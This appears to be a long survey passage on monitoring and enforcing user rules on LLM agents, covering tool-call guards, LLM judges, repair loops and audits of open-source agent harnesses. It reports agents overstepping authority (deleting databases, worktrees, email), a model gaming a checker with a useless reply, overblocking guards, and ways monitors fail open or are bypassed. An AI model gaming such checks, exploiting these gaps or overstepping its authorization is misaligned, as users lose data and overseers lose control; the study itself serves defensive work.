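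These tests also included a guard that asks the same model to judge each call. With Opus, airline success was about the same with this guard (54 percent) as without one (52 percent), but shop success fell from 46.5 to 38.6 percent. So this kind of guard doesn't always block as much as the one in the SOPBench test, which let the agent finish only 24 percent of permitted tasks.

### Simpler rules and generated checks

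*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) uses rules that consist of an event, a condition and a response. For example, if the agent is about to transfer money and the recipient isn't a verified family member, the harness asks the user. Handwritten rules caught more than 90 percent of a coding agent's risky programs. They also stopped every hazardous action by an agent that controlled a robot, but that agent's success on safe tasks fell from 58.6 to 54.3 percent. The checks took a few milliseconds.

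When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules instead, they caught 87 percent of the risky code, but some were much too broad. For example, o1 turned a guideline against pouring liquids when the results would be unsafe into a ban on all pouring, which would also stop the robot from watering a plant.

In *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025), a model writes both a Python function that enforces a rule and a formal specification of what the function must do. A verifier then tries to prove that the function meets the specification. The model's instructions include an example very close to the email rule: "The agent cannot send emails to non-company addresses".

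The weak point is how the function gets its input. During a session, another model call extracts the recipients from the agent's text. In the example from the instructions, the text gives one recipient's email address but only the name of the other, Dona, yet the extracted list includes the address dona@example.com for her. The proof covers only what the function does with the addresses it receives, so it does not protect against a wrong one. For email, a harness can avoid this risk by reading the recipient fields of the tool call directly.

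Miculicich and colleagues also measured how the response to a violation affects an agent's work. They ran Gemini 2.5 Flash on tasks in which an attacker tries to misdirect the agent.

| Response to a violation | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| End the task | 0% | 0% |
| Block the whole action | 0% | 38.1% |
| Block only the offending tool call | 0% | 44.6% |
| Explain the violation and ask for a new plan | 11.9% | 62.1% |
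| Block the tool call, explain and ask for a new plan | 0% | 63.3% |

Blocking actions and explaining why worked best, which supports ContrAgent's practice of returning a reason and a next step. Explanations alone let some attacks through, and blocking alone left the agent stuck more often. Formal verification had little measurable effect because the attack rate had already reached zero before Miculicich and colleagues added it.

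### What the scores measure

Soteria and Agent-C block any call that would break one of their formal rules, and the researchers then count violations of those same rules. A score of 100 percent confirms that the software works as designed, but doesn't test whether the formal rules capture the policy's intended meaning.

In one of the airline runs, a customer wanted to cancel two reservations, and the unguarded agent upgraded one of them to business class before canceling both. He and colleagues call the upgrade a workaround that the policy doesn't permit. But their two formal rules for cancellation accept any business-class reservation, provided the agent has looked it up and checked that the customer hasn't flown. An agent that upgraded the reservation and then took those two steps before canceling would satisfy the rules.

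The researchers also had the advantage of working from the benchmarks' own policies, which are far more explicit than a typical user's remark. Kamath and colleagues encoded the τ-bench policies, and Xiao and colleagues compiled the SOPBench procedures. He and colleagues spent a few hours on each of three benchmarks, producing 24, 33 and 41 formulas. They corrected some formulas and added others while auditing the results, so the final rules had the benefit of hindsight.

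The SOPBench result is stronger evidence in this respect, because the benchmark's labels, not ContrAgent's own rules, determine which tasks the agent should refuse. The same rules did less well when Xiao and colleagues applied them to 5,435 recorded runs in which models had broken the procedure. They detected 75 percent of the violations overall, but only 55 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model in the live test. Xiao and colleagues attribute the misses to gaps in what the rules cover, but that doesn't explain why the same rules blocked 98 percent of forbidden tasks in the live test. The rules raised false alarms in under 1 percent of safe runs for 19 of the 23 models.

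Replaying a recorded run shows whether a monitor would have blocked a call, but not what the agent would have done next. The agent might have recovered and finished the task, or found another way to take the forbidden action. When Xiao and colleagues replayed attacks from the AgentDojo benchmark on 22 models, they counted a blocked attack as stopped and a blocked task as failed. This may overstate how many attacks a monitor stops and understate how many tasks the agent can still finish. By this count, ContrAgent cut the share of successful attacks from 18.0 to 5.3 percent and wrongly interfered with 0.8 percent of legitimate tasks. However, it took the legitimate recipients for each task partly from the benchmark's reference solution, which a real harness would not have.

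The tests differ in how they count overblocking. SOPBench reports it most clearly because it scores permitted tasks separately. The main results for Agent-C and Soteria don't distinguish tasks that the guard wrongly blocked from tasks that the agent failed on its own. None of these tests measures how often a monitor would interrupt the user. An assistant that asks before every deletion perfectly follows a rule to ask first, but the user may soon start approving requests without reading them.

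### Rules that a user states during a conversation

In the experiments with ContrAgent, Agent-C, Soteria, AgentSpec and VeriGuard, the rules came from a policy, a list of risks or a request that existed before the agent started work. None of the experiments tested a rule that a user adds partway through a conversation and later relaxes.

*From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) describes a car assistant in which a language model compiles a prepared policy into rules at the first turn of a conversation. One rule checks the position of each window and requires the assistant to close any that is more than 20 percent open. Although the compilation happens during the session, the rules come from the prepared policy and not from anything the driver said.

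*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) presents a gate whose constraints the agent's own model compiles from the conversation. The paper contrasts this with earlier monitors that check a specification written in advance. It also measures how much the compiled rules vary between attempts. This variation matters because the same user sentence could produce a strict rule in one session and a loose one in another.

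*TellOnce* (2026) turns a user's corrections to a coding agent into lasting rules for later tasks. If a rule applies everywhere and code can check it, as with an explicit word limit, the system writes a program to do so. An LLM judges rules that require interpretation, and rules with no reliable check remain as guidance for the agent. Before activating a check, the system generates three to nine cases that obey the rule, break it or fall outside it, and the check must classify all of them correctly. This test could catch a blanket ban like the one on pouring, if the cases include a harmless example.

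A realistic test for a chat assistant would have users state rules in their own words, change some of them later, and make both permitted and forbidden requests. It would need to score how accurately the harness recorded the rules as well as how well the monitor enforced them, because a monitor can't enforce a rule that the harness failed to record.

The deletion rule also depends on who records the user's confirmation. For actions that need approval, Agent-C's tests added a tool, action_confirmed, that the model calls to record the user's approval in the trace. The model could therefore record an approval that the user never gave. *NOMOS* (2026), which compiles written policies into checks on tool calls, prevents this by taking facts only from tool results and the user's messages, never from the agent's claims.

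## Can a check on the final reply catch violations?

Monitoring tool calls can't catch violations of the 100-word limit or the ban on condescension, because both concern the text of the reply, which the harness can test only after the model has written it. Code can check the word limit almost perfectly. Checking for condescension requires an LLM judge, and the check is only as accurate as that judge.

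### Rules that code can decide

A programmatic checker is a short program that reads a reply and returns true or false. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), which uses such checkers to train models, leaves these kinds of rules to code:

- the number of words, characters, sentences or paragraphs
- words that must or must not appear
- the language of the reply
- required opening or closing text
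- list formats, output formats and punctuation

A language model extracts these rules from the prompt and writes a Python function for each. The system runs each new function once on a sample reply. If the function crashes or takes too long, the model rewrites it. If it still fails after three rewrites, the system discards it.

This only shows that the function runs. A function that counts characters instead of words would pass too. To catch that mistake, the harness needs sample replies with known answers, like the test cases that *TellOnce* generates before it activates a check.

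Code can also test something close to the rule instead of the rule itself. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang et al., 2026) tested 21 rules for business writing, using code for formatting, vocabulary and sentence structure, and an LLM judge for tone, contradictions and unsupported claims. One vocabulary rule requires positive language, with words like "opportunity" and without words like "problem". Code can look for these words, but a reply that avoids all the negative ones can still be discouraging. Similarly, searching for phrases such as "as I already explained" would be an easy test for condescension, but it would catch only a few bad replies.

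Purpura and colleagues also counted a rule as followed if the reply scored at least half marks on it. That may be good enough for comparing models, but an invariant needs a stricter test. With a limit of 25 words per sentence, a reply could pass even if half its sentences were too long.

### Barring invalid tokens during generation

For some of these rules, software can prevent the violation instead of checking for it. A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. In constrained decoding, a program rules out every token that could not lead to valid output before the model picks the next one. The tool Outlines does this by compiling the required format into a finite automaton, the same kind of machine that runtime monitors use.

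Restricting which tokens the model can choose enforces a format rule or a banned word at the capability-bound level, since the model can't produce the forbidden text. The harness doesn't need to hold the reply back, because no invalid text appears. But it must either run the model itself or use a provider that offers this control.

*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested five small models on 14 tasks that required structured data. The share of outputs in the right format ranged from 79 to 100 percent without constraints and rose to 100 percent for every model with them. Some content errors also disappeared. For example, two models had written the prices on a receipt as text, but when the format required numbers, they wrote the correct ones.

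Other errors remained. One task required a web search and an email. The smallest model requested only the search, with or without constraints, because the format allowed only one request. Another model requested both, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found the same limit in tool calls. For two models whose calls were already in the right format, constrained decoding didn't change the share of correct calls. For a third model, it raised the share of valid calls by 15.5 percentage points but the share of correct calls by only 5.5 points. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns that a rigid format can even hurt a small model's performance, because the model may need free text to work out the answer.

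*Validation and Simulation Catch Different Errors* (Hedayati Pirouzan, 2026) reports on 150 electronic circuits designed by GPT-4o mini. Software checked each design's format, its wiring and whether a simulator would run it, and 33 designs failed at least one check. Constrained decoding would have prevented only three of those failures, or 2 percent of the 150 designs, because only three designs broke the format. Most of the others had wiring faults, such as a part with one end connected to nothing. A format can list the permitted parts, but it can't require that every wire connect to something.

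Even in those three cases, constrained decoding might not have helped the user. Two of the designs used a part that the format didn't include, a relay in one and a Zener diode in the other. If the software had forced the model to pick a listed part, the user might have received a working simulation of a different circuit. Instead, the software rejected the design and named the missing part. Similarly, a harness could force a reply to end at word 100, but if the model hadn't planned for the limit, the user would get the first 100 words of a longer answer.

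Rules about exact wording allow a stronger method. For a rule such as "Always quote our price list word for word," *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026), a catalogue of ways to combine models with rules, proposes that the model return only a passage number and that code insert the passage. This prevents misquotation, though the model can still choose the wrong passage. In a related design for translating emergency alerts, the model filled slots in a text that code had built around the official hazard term. The term and all the facts appeared word for word in 99 percent of 120 alerts, compared with 45 percent when the same model translated freely.

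### Check, explain, regenerate

When a reply fails a check, the harness can ask for another one. The loop goes like this:

1. The checker tests the reply against every rule in force.
2. If the reply passes, the harness delivers it.
3. If it fails, the harness sends the model the faulty reply and an explanation, such as "This has 142 words and the limit is 100."
4. The model writes a new reply, and the harness runs all the checks again, since fixing one fault may introduce another.
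5. After a set number of attempts, or when the same fault comes back, the harness stops and uses a fallback.

The explanation matters because a model that receives the same prompt again will often make the same mistake. In one experiment in *Hybrid AI Patterns*, a model had to repair faulty rules it had written in a formal language. The first repair succeeded in 5 of 10 runs when the message gave only what the checker had expected, and in all 10 when the message gave the fix.

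*Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) tested the loop on nine instructions that GPT-4.1 had failed to follow. In one case, the model's first text was far from the required word count. With detailed feedback, the model edited sentences to improve the text each round and kept it on topic. When told only that it had failed, the model did not satisfy three of the nine instructions within the permitted rounds, and it needed 11 rounds for a fourth. By contrast, *GraphInstruct* (2026), which had GPT-4o mini generate graphs, found that a bare pass or fail produced 75 percent of the improvement. GPT-4.1 had already failed the nine instructions, so they were probably the kind where it most needed to know what was wrong.

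The number of attempts has to be small, because a model that fails once often fails again. If a model broke a rule 10 percent of the time and attempts were independent, three in a row would fail only once in a thousand cases. In the circuit study, however, 23 of the 67 designs that went through the repair loop still had faulty wiring or an invalid format when it stopped. The loop in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), which improves an agent's prompt, allows three attempts and then restores the last version that worked. A reply has no earlier version to restore, so the harness has to deliver it with a note, deliver nothing, or ask the user.

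The loop improves only what the checker measures. Hedayati Pirouzan compared 45 designs before and after repair. The number with valid wiring rose from 18 to 38, but the number with the parts the user had asked for rose only from 30 to 32.

The check also must not rely on the model's own account. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) recommends that the software read the result through a different route than the one that produced it. For the word limit, the software should count the words in the text the user will see, including any links or footers the harness adds, rather than use a count the model reports.

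A checker can fail to return an answer, and the harness must not treat that as a pass. *Hybrid AI Patterns* gives two examples from a programming competition. One system recorded "yes" whenever it couldn't reach its judge, and another recorded an unreadable verdict as "clean", so both would have looked most reliable when their checks weren't working.

### Replies that pass without answering

A reply can pass an automated check and still be useless. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) gave frontier models ordinary requests with an extra rule that code could check. In one case, the rule required exactly five numbers in the reply. Without the rule, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote a full explanation that three LLM judges rated 9.33 out of 10. With it, the model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which passed the check but was rated 2.00.

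More generally, the models that satisfied the most rules tended to give worse answers. Training against a checker made the problem worse. In five experiments on three small models, rewarding only a passed check raised the average share of satisfied rules from 27 to 45 percent but lowered average answer quality from 4.51 to 2.96. When Yoon and colleagues also rewarded replies that the original model would have been likely to give without the rule, the share rose only to 35 percent, but quality stayed about the same, at 4.59.

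A repair loop creates pressure similar to training, although it doesn't train the model. The harness rejects replies until one passes, and the easiest way to meet a word limit is to say very little. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* notes a related risk in loops that keep the whole exchange in the prompt. As the checker's objections accumulate, the model may learn to satisfy the checker instead of doing the task. A harness that enforces a word limit should therefore also test whether the reply still answers the question, which usually requires a judge.

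### How often is an LLM judge wrong?

*SEQUOR* tested four candidate judges on 500 rules paired with 500 tasks. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 wrote two replies to each pair, one that followed the rule and one that deliberately broke it, and the candidates judged whether each reply followed its rule. GPT-oss-120B, chosen as the judge for its efficiency, accepted 88.3 percent of the compliant replies and caught 98.8 percent of the violations. GLM-4.7 accepted 91.1 percent of the compliant replies.

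Because most replies comply, even a small false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. If 900 of 1,000 replies follow the rule, the judge wrongly rejects 11.5 percent of the 900, or about 104, and correctly rejects 99 of the 100 violations. About half of its alarms are false. (It gave no readable verdict on another 0.2 percent of compliant replies.) The table repeats the calculation for other compliance rates.

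| Replies that comply | False alarms per 1,000 replies | Violations caught | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 58 | 494 | 10% |
| 90% | 104 | 99 | 51% |
| 99% | 114 | 10 | 92% |
| 99.9% | 115 | 1 | 99% |

The better the model follows the rule, the more likely an alarm is to be false. How much this matters depends on what the harness does after an alarm. If it only asks for a rewrite, a false alarm wastes some time and perhaps makes the reply slightly worse. That may be acceptable at 90 percent compliance, because the judge reduces the violations that get through from 100 to about one per 1,000 replies. If the harness withholds the reply or interrupts the user, the judge would soon become intolerable for a model that already complies 99 percent of the time. The LLM guard in the SOPBench test had the same problem with actions, blocking most of the permitted tasks.

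Both error rates are uncertain, partly because the researchers inspected only some of the sample replies by hand. The true rate of false alarms may be lower than the measured one, because if a model tried to follow a hard rule and failed, the test counted the judge's correct rejection as a mistake. The catch rate probably overstates how well the judge would catch real violations. A reply that breaks a rule on purpose tends to break it plainly, whereas a real violation may be one stray word in a long text. The rules were also easy to judge, because *SEQUOR* had already discarded those on which its judges often disagreed.

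The judge's errors also affect the benchmark's scores. If the judge accepts 88.3 percent of compliant replies and its mistakes on different rules are independent, a model that followed three rules perfectly would score about 69 percent.

### Disputed cases

Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested judges on harder material in *RUBRICEVAL*. They collected replies that models had written normally, so the violations weren't deliberate, and kept only the cases on which four LLM judges disagreed. If the four agreed on a second look, the case went into an easy set. Otherwise, two more judges, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, reviewed the arguments, and if those two agreed, the case went into a hard set with their verdict as the correct answer.

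The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's success on compliant replies and on violations. Guessing would score 50 percent.

| Judge | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | not tested | 56% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 90% | 76% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | not tested | 83% |
| o3 | not tested | 85% |

GPT-4o, which many benchmarks have used as a judge, did little better than guessing on the hard set. These numbers don't measure how often a judge errs on ordinary replies, because Pan and colleagues selected the cases for disagreement. o3's first place doesn't mean much either, since o3 helped decide which answers were correct, though DeepSeek-R1 also helped and scored only 74 percent. Two people who checked a sample of 160 cases from both sets agreed with the official answers 85 percent of the time, so this test can't show that a judge is much more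 accurate than that.

The hard set shows that a judge with high average accuracy can still be unreliable on some cases. GPT-oss-120B was right in about 94 percent of cases in *SEQUOR*'s validation but scored 76 percent on the hard set. Disagreement between judges helps identify such cases. On a set of 506 cases labeled by people, the four judges were right 96.6 percent of the time when they all agreed, but a majority vote was right only 69.5 percent of the time when they didn't. A harness could therefore act on unanimous verdicts and handle split ones more cautiously. People sometimes disagree too, in which case no verdict can be right for all of them.

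### Partial violations and changing verdicts

Many real violations are partial. An assistant told to support every claim with a source may do so for four claims out of five. In *MCJudgeBench*, Lee, Koh and colleagues (2026) had people label 653 rule checks as "yes", "partial" or "no", then asked judges to do the same. The judges often marked partial cases as "yes".

This weakness doesn't show in overall accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored best, with 85.8 percent of its labels correct. But the correct label was "yes" in 555 of the 653 cases, so a judge that always answered "yes" would have scored 85.0 percent and caught no violations. A partial violation of an invariant is still a violation. A harness can count "partial" as a failure, but it will still miss the violations that the judge labels "yes".

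Lee and colleagues also asked each judge the same question five times, with the usual randomness in its output. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict at least once on 3 percent of the rule checks, GPT-5.2 on 9 percent and Llama 3.2 3B on 35 percent. Judges told the three labels apart better when they could reason before answering, but their verdicts were not always more consistent. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict on 14 percent of the checks when it reasoned first. Even with the randomness turned off, changing the order or layout of the judge's prompt altered between 3 and 11 percent of the verdicts.

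An inconsistent judge is a particular problem in a repair loop, because every new attempt is another chance for the judge to make a mistake. Suppose a model breaks the rule in all three attempts and the judge's mistakes are independent. If the judge catches 98.8 percent of violations, the loop will approve a violating reply and show it to the user 3.6 percent of the time. If the judge catches 80 percent, this will happen 49 percent of the time.

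Some of these errors are easy to avoid. One example in the benchmark asks for two sentences without the letter "e", and the sample reply contains the word "tree", which code would detect every time.

### Judging long agent work

An agent's reply may be a report of many pages, and some rules concern the work that led to it. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 2,458 human-labeled cases. The cases included research reports, which averaged 7,100 tokens, and records of coding sessions, which averaged 49,400. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on the reports, with a balanced accuracy of 94.7 percent, and GPT-5.4 did best on the coding sessions, with 89.4 percent. The human labelers scored 94.5 and 90.5 percent against the final labels, so the best models came close to careful human readers.

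These cases were clearer than many user rules, though, because Peng and colleagues had removed criteria that depended on personal preference or that nobody could settle from the text. A rule like "Never sound condescending" might have been removed. For tone, the best comparison comes from Purpura and colleagues, whose judge, GPT-4o mini, agreed with two human experts 82 and 83 percent of the time across all the rules it judged. The experts agreed with each other 94 percent of the time. The same judge rated every model as keeping the requested tone in more than 99 percent of replies, which may mean that the models were excellent at tone or that the judge was lenient.

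In the coding and research cases, judges made two typical errors: they accepted partial evidence as full compliance, or they added requirements that the rule didn't contain. When a judge had to check four or five rules in one call on a coding session, every model tested did worse, often by more than ten points. A harness with several rules should therefore check each one in a separate call where possible. Asking the same judge three to five times and taking the majority helped somewhat, but more votes added little because voting can't correct an error that the judge makes every time.

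### When the writer and the checker are the same model

An experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues bears on whether a developer should use one model for both jobs. In 18,000 simulated tasks, such as applying a refund policy or screening a transaction, one agent did its part and then handed the task to a second. Code scored each agent separately against its contract, so no judge could distort the results. In a third of the tasks, both agents ran on Mistral Small. In the rest, the second agent ran on a different model.

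When both agents used the same model, at least one failed in 2,418 of 6,000 tasks, and both failed in 2,177 of those, or 90 percent. If their failures had been independent, the figure would have been about 24 percent. Part of the overlap may have come from the handover, since a bad result from the first agent could mislead the second. But in a smaller experiment where the agents worked separately, two copies of the same model still failed together in about 83 percent of the tasks where either failed.

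Using a different model helped, but less than one might hope. The overlap was 74 percent with another model from the same company and 79 percent with one from a different company. The 74 percent is partly due to the replacement being a weaker model, which often failed when the other model did not. Whether the two models came from the same company made no consistent difference.

This suggests that a final checker using the same model as the writer will miss many of the writer's violations. The experiment didn't test this directly, because the second agent had its own task and didn't judge the first agent's work. All the models were also small. Judging may be easier than writing, since a model that drifts into a long answer while solving a problem might notice the length when asked only about that. However, the models in DriftBench almost never reported their own departures from a brief.

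A checker that tends to fail when the model fails could let many more violations through. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 10 of 100 replies. A checker that misses a tenth of violations, independently of what caused them, lets about one through. If the checker instead misses 92 percent of them, the rate at which the second agent failed when the first had failed, it lets about nine through.

Strong judges from different companies seem to overlap much less. Peng and colleagues compared the mistakes of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, and the average overlap was 16 percent for research reports and 21 percent for coding sessions. A second judge of a different kind can therefore correct many of the first one's errors. The harness still has to decide how to combine the two verdicts. If two judges each had the error rates from *SEQUOR*'s validation and erred independently, the results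 would be:

| The harness rejects a reply when | Compliant replies rejected | Violations caught |
|---|---|---|
| Either judge objects | 22% | 99.99% |
| Both judges object | 1.3% | 97.6% |

For a hard rule, either objection should be enough to hold back the reply. *Hybrid AI Patterns* recommends this method where wrongly holding something back does much less harm than wrongly letting it through, but warns that every added source brings its own false alarms. For a soft rule like the one about condescension, requiring both objections would spare the user many pointless rewrites.

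### Actions already taken and rules never received

A check on the final reply runs after the agent's tool calls. If the assistant has emailed an outside address, the check may detect this from the reply, but too late to stop the email. Rejecting the reply could make things worse, because "I sent the draft to your lawyer" might be the only notice the user gets. Bhardwaj and colleagues distinguish refusing an action beforehand from refusing it afterward, and their software lists the products in which it can't refuse beforehand. For the email and deletion rules, only a refusal before the action protects the user.

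The assistant can also send text through a tool call. If the user's ban on condescension covers emails that the assistant writes, the harness has to check the body of each email before sending it. A check on the final reply would be too late, because the recipient may already be reading the email. During a repair loop, the harness should let the model change only the text of the rejected reply, because a model that can still use its tools might send the email again.

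A checker also can't enforce a rule it doesn't have. If compaction has removed the word limit from the conversation and the harness builds the judge's prompt from the same summary, neither the writer nor the judge has the rule, and a 300-word reply passes. An outdated list causes the opposite error. If the user has raised the limit to 200 words and the checker still has the old number, it will reject replies that the user would accept. The checker therefore needs the same up-to-date list of rules that pinning requires.

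To check a reply against the ban on condescension, the judge also needs the earlier conversation and has to find the relevant remark in it. For example, "As you know, a loop repeats a block of code" may sound condescending only because the user has just said they don't know what a loop does.

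## What do deployed assistants enforce today?

Most deployed agents already run code checks on what their models produce, but the checks often cover only part of what the program needs. Ordinary users can add their own rules, mostly through features that only pass them to the model. The best evidence about the checks comes from open-source agents, whose code anyone can read. In October 2026, Weng and colleagues, who devised the three levels of assurance, examined 40 popular ones, including OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenClaw.

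### What the programs check

In these programs, 496 pieces of code call a model. The calls produce 917 kinds of output, and 48 percent of these determine what the program does next or run as code. Only the program or another model uses 71 percent of the outputs, so no person sees them before they take effect.

The programs place 5,017 constraints on these calls and enforce 78 percent of them in code. Enforcement is weakest for constraints that apply to the prompt, where 67 percent are only requests to the model and the program never verifies the result. Code can't test some of these, such as an instruction to reason carefully, but it could check all 268 that concern form, such as the maximum length of a list or the exact names allowed. For example, the trading system TradingAgents prompts its model to pick at most eight market indicators by their exact names, but its code checks only that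 the reply contains a tool call.

Many existing checks keep the program running. After a call, 557 checks extract or clean up the usable part of the reply, and 479 handle errors and retries. Only 114 test whether a value is on a permitted list or within a range, the kind of test needed to enforce the rule against outside email. Outputs that steer the program get little extra protection. At the calls that produce them, 20.5 percent of constraints are prompt-only, compared with 22.1 percent at other calls.

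### What the programs should check

A missing check leaves no trace in the code, so Weng and colleagues needed a standard that didn't come from the code. They divided the work among four AI agents:

1. A specification agent reads the code and describes what the call has to achieve, without mentioning how the program does it.
2. A derivation agent receives only that description and lists the constraints the call needs. It has to justify each one with a failure that could happen without it, and no constraint may rule out legitimate behavior.
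3. An extraction agent receives only the code and lists the constraints that the program implements.
4. A comparison agent decides whether the program meets each expected constraint.

The separation matters because an analyst who reads the code first tends to overlook whatever its developers overlooked.

The programs failed to meet 63 percent of the 2,699 expected constraints. The most common failure, affecting 39 percent of all constraints, was a relevant check that covered only some values or some paths through the code. For another 15 percent there was no corresponding check, for 5 percent the code allowed what the constraint forbids, and for 4 percent the check came too late or was too weak. Constraints on the model's reply were unmet most often, at 72 percent.

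Although 82 percent of the calls have code checks both before and after them, only 26 of the 492 calls (5.3 percent) meet their whole expected contract. This measure is strict, because a call has five or six expected constraints on average and fails if it misses any of them. The median call meets a third of its contract.

Gemini CLI has an optional policy check that asks a model whether a proposed tool call is allowed. The check protects very little because the program allows the call if the model's answer is empty or unreadable, or if the request fails. Two later safeguards would block the call if they received an error, but they never do because the policy check has already turned the error into an approval.

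### From gaps to failures

Weng and colleagues traced each of the 1,697 gaps by hand to see whether a bad reply could pass through it and reach code that acts on the reply. This was possible for only 290 gaps, so most are not security holes. For 114 of the 290, the missing constraint would have blocked the path or at least narrowed it. These 114 gaps belong to 60 mechanisms, each with a single cause in the code.

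Of the 60 mechanisms, 38 led to a failure when the researchers ran the code. Many of these failures required an attacker to plant text where the model would read it, but some needed only an ordinary model error. In all five runs, JARVIS, an assistant that picks tools from a list, chose one that wasn't on the list. In the browser agent Skyvern, the policy check correctly denied a click, but the code that performs clicks never read the decision. The coding agent CodeWhale runs a reply as a program if it contains a certain marker. In one test, the model refused to run an attacker's code but mentioned the marker in its refusal, and CodeWhale ran two fragments of the explanation.

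Weng and colleagues then wrote the smallest patch that would enforce each missing constraint. The patches stopped the original exploit in all 38 cases and a variant in 35, but they fully closed only 23 of the mechanisms. Some of the other 15 needed a judgment about meaning that code couldn't make, and others needed a stronger sandbox (a restricted environment for running code) than a patch could provide.

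These tests show that the failures can happen but don't measure how often. They used up to ten wordings per mechanism and one DeepSeek model in place of each product's usual one. The 22 mechanisms that never triggered aren't necessarily safe. In 15 of them, the model or its provider's safety system declined to produce the harmful value, and another model might produce it.

### Can the expected contracts be trusted?

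The 63 percent figure depends on which constraints the derivation agent considered necessary, and other analysts might have listed different ones. People reviewed every expected constraint without access to the code, but the reviewers were three of the paper's authors. Their agreement was 0.95 on one standard measure and 0.60 on another, where 1 is perfect. The measures differ because the reviewers accepted nearly every constraint but agreed less reliably on which few were wrong. Agreement also can't prove that a constraint is necessary, since two reviewers may accept the same unnecessary one.

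All four agents ran on the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so a misunderstanding of a call's purpose could have carried over from one step to the next. Reviewers also found 48 descriptions in which the specification agent had included details of the code, but excluding those descriptions changed the share of unmet constraints by less than one percentage point.

The definition of "unmet" matters more, since counting partial checks as met would lower the unmet share from 63 to 24 percent. A partial check may be adequate in practice, or it may miss the one case that matters. The runtime tests show which is true for the 38 mechanisms that triggered, but these account for only 68 of the 1,697 gaps. The 63 percent is therefore best read as an estimate of how incomplete the contracts are, not how dangerous the programs are. The finding about the 268 prompt constraints is firmer because it comes from the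 code alone.

The expected contracts also describe what each call needs to do its job. They don't include rules an individual user might add, so a program could meet its whole contract and still have no way to enforce "no email outside the company".

### What users can set themselves

Commercial assistants offer several features for such rules. The table sorts them by level of assurance.

| Feature | What it does | Level of assurance | Who can set it |
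|---|---|---|---|
| Saved custom instructions | Adds the user's text to each conversation | Prompt-only | Any user |
| Project rule file | Adds a file's text to the prompt | Prompt-only | Anyone who can edit the project, usually a developer |
| Permission prompt | Holds an action until the user approves it | Code-checked, with the user as the judge | Any user, where the product offers it |
| Allow and deny lists | Compares a requested tool or command with stored patterns | Code-checked, or capability-bound if the only suitable tool is removed | Mostly developers and administrators |
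| Script before a tool call | Runs custom code that can block the call | Code-checked | Developers |
| Cloud policy engine | Checks tool calls outside the agent's own program | Code-checked | Developers and administrators |
| Sandbox | Limits which files and networks a command can reach | Capability-bound | Mostly developers and administrators |
| Account connection | Gives or denies the assistant access to a mailbox or drive | Capability-bound | Any user |

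An ordinary user can save a 100-word limit on replies in ChatGPT's custom instructions, but it is only a request to the model. The same is true of "Never sound condescending". The user can enforce the email rule by not connecting a mailbox, but that blocks internal email too. To block only external email, someone has to write a script that checks the recipient fields, such as a Claude Code hook, or a rule for a policy engine like the one in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore. The deletion rule is the easiest for a nonprogrammer to enforce, because a permission prompt does almost exactly what it requires.

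Adding more text at the prompt-only level gives weak protection. HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* reports that an agent in the coding tool Cursor deleted the database and backups of a company called PocketOS. PocketOS founder Jer Crane wrote that Cursor's built-in rules and the project's own rules had both failed. Both sets of rules were instructions to the same model, so a single mistake by the model could violate both.

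Permission prompts have a different weakness, because people approve things they haven't thought through. In Mergify's *the day my ai agent deleted 29 git worktrees*, an engineer describes saying "yeah go ahead" to a cleanup of "all worktrees" (separate working folders for the same project) without considering what the request covered. The agent then deleted every one with an option that overrides the usual protection for unsaved changes. Users can also turn the prompts off. A commenter on tamnd's post *Claude CLI deleted my home directory and wiped my Mac* describes a Claude Code option, --dangerously-skip-permissions, that makes the agent run commands without asking.

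Deny lists can miss an action that takes an unexpected form. *A Claude Code plugin that catch destructive Git and filesystem commands* (kenryu, 2025) presents such a filter on Hacker News. A commenter there objected that when a command fails, Claude Code sometimes writes it into a file and runs the file. A filter that reads only the command line would miss the command. This is one person's observation, but it fits the theoretical requirement that every relevant action pass through the monitor.

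### How often agents exceed their authority

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that agents exceeded their authority in 19.2 percent of runs. This figure is widely repeated, but it isn't an estimate of how often agents overstep in everyday use.

The researchers collected 44 documented cases in which an agent did something its user hadn't authorized, and expanded them into 286 tasks. Each task includes the user's instruction, criteria for completing it, and a list of actions the user hasn't authorized. In one, the agent may consult a forum about a programming error but may not post there from the user's account. The paper opens with an agent that deletes email when asked only for suggestions, much as in Summer Yue's case.

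Four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, attempted every task at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs. An LLM judge decided whether the agent had taken a listed unauthorized action. A human annotator labeled 100 of the runs and agreed with the judge 97 percent of the time. Agents took unauthorized actions in 10.5 percent of runs with the best combination of model, effort and harness, and in 26.6 percent with the worst.

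Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one, but this holds only if the user's tasks resemble the benchmark's. The researchers built the benchmark tasks from known failures and added pressure to overstep, so typical errands should produce fewer violations. But the judge checked only for the listed actions, so the agents may have overstepped in other ways. The tasks were also limited to five minutes each.

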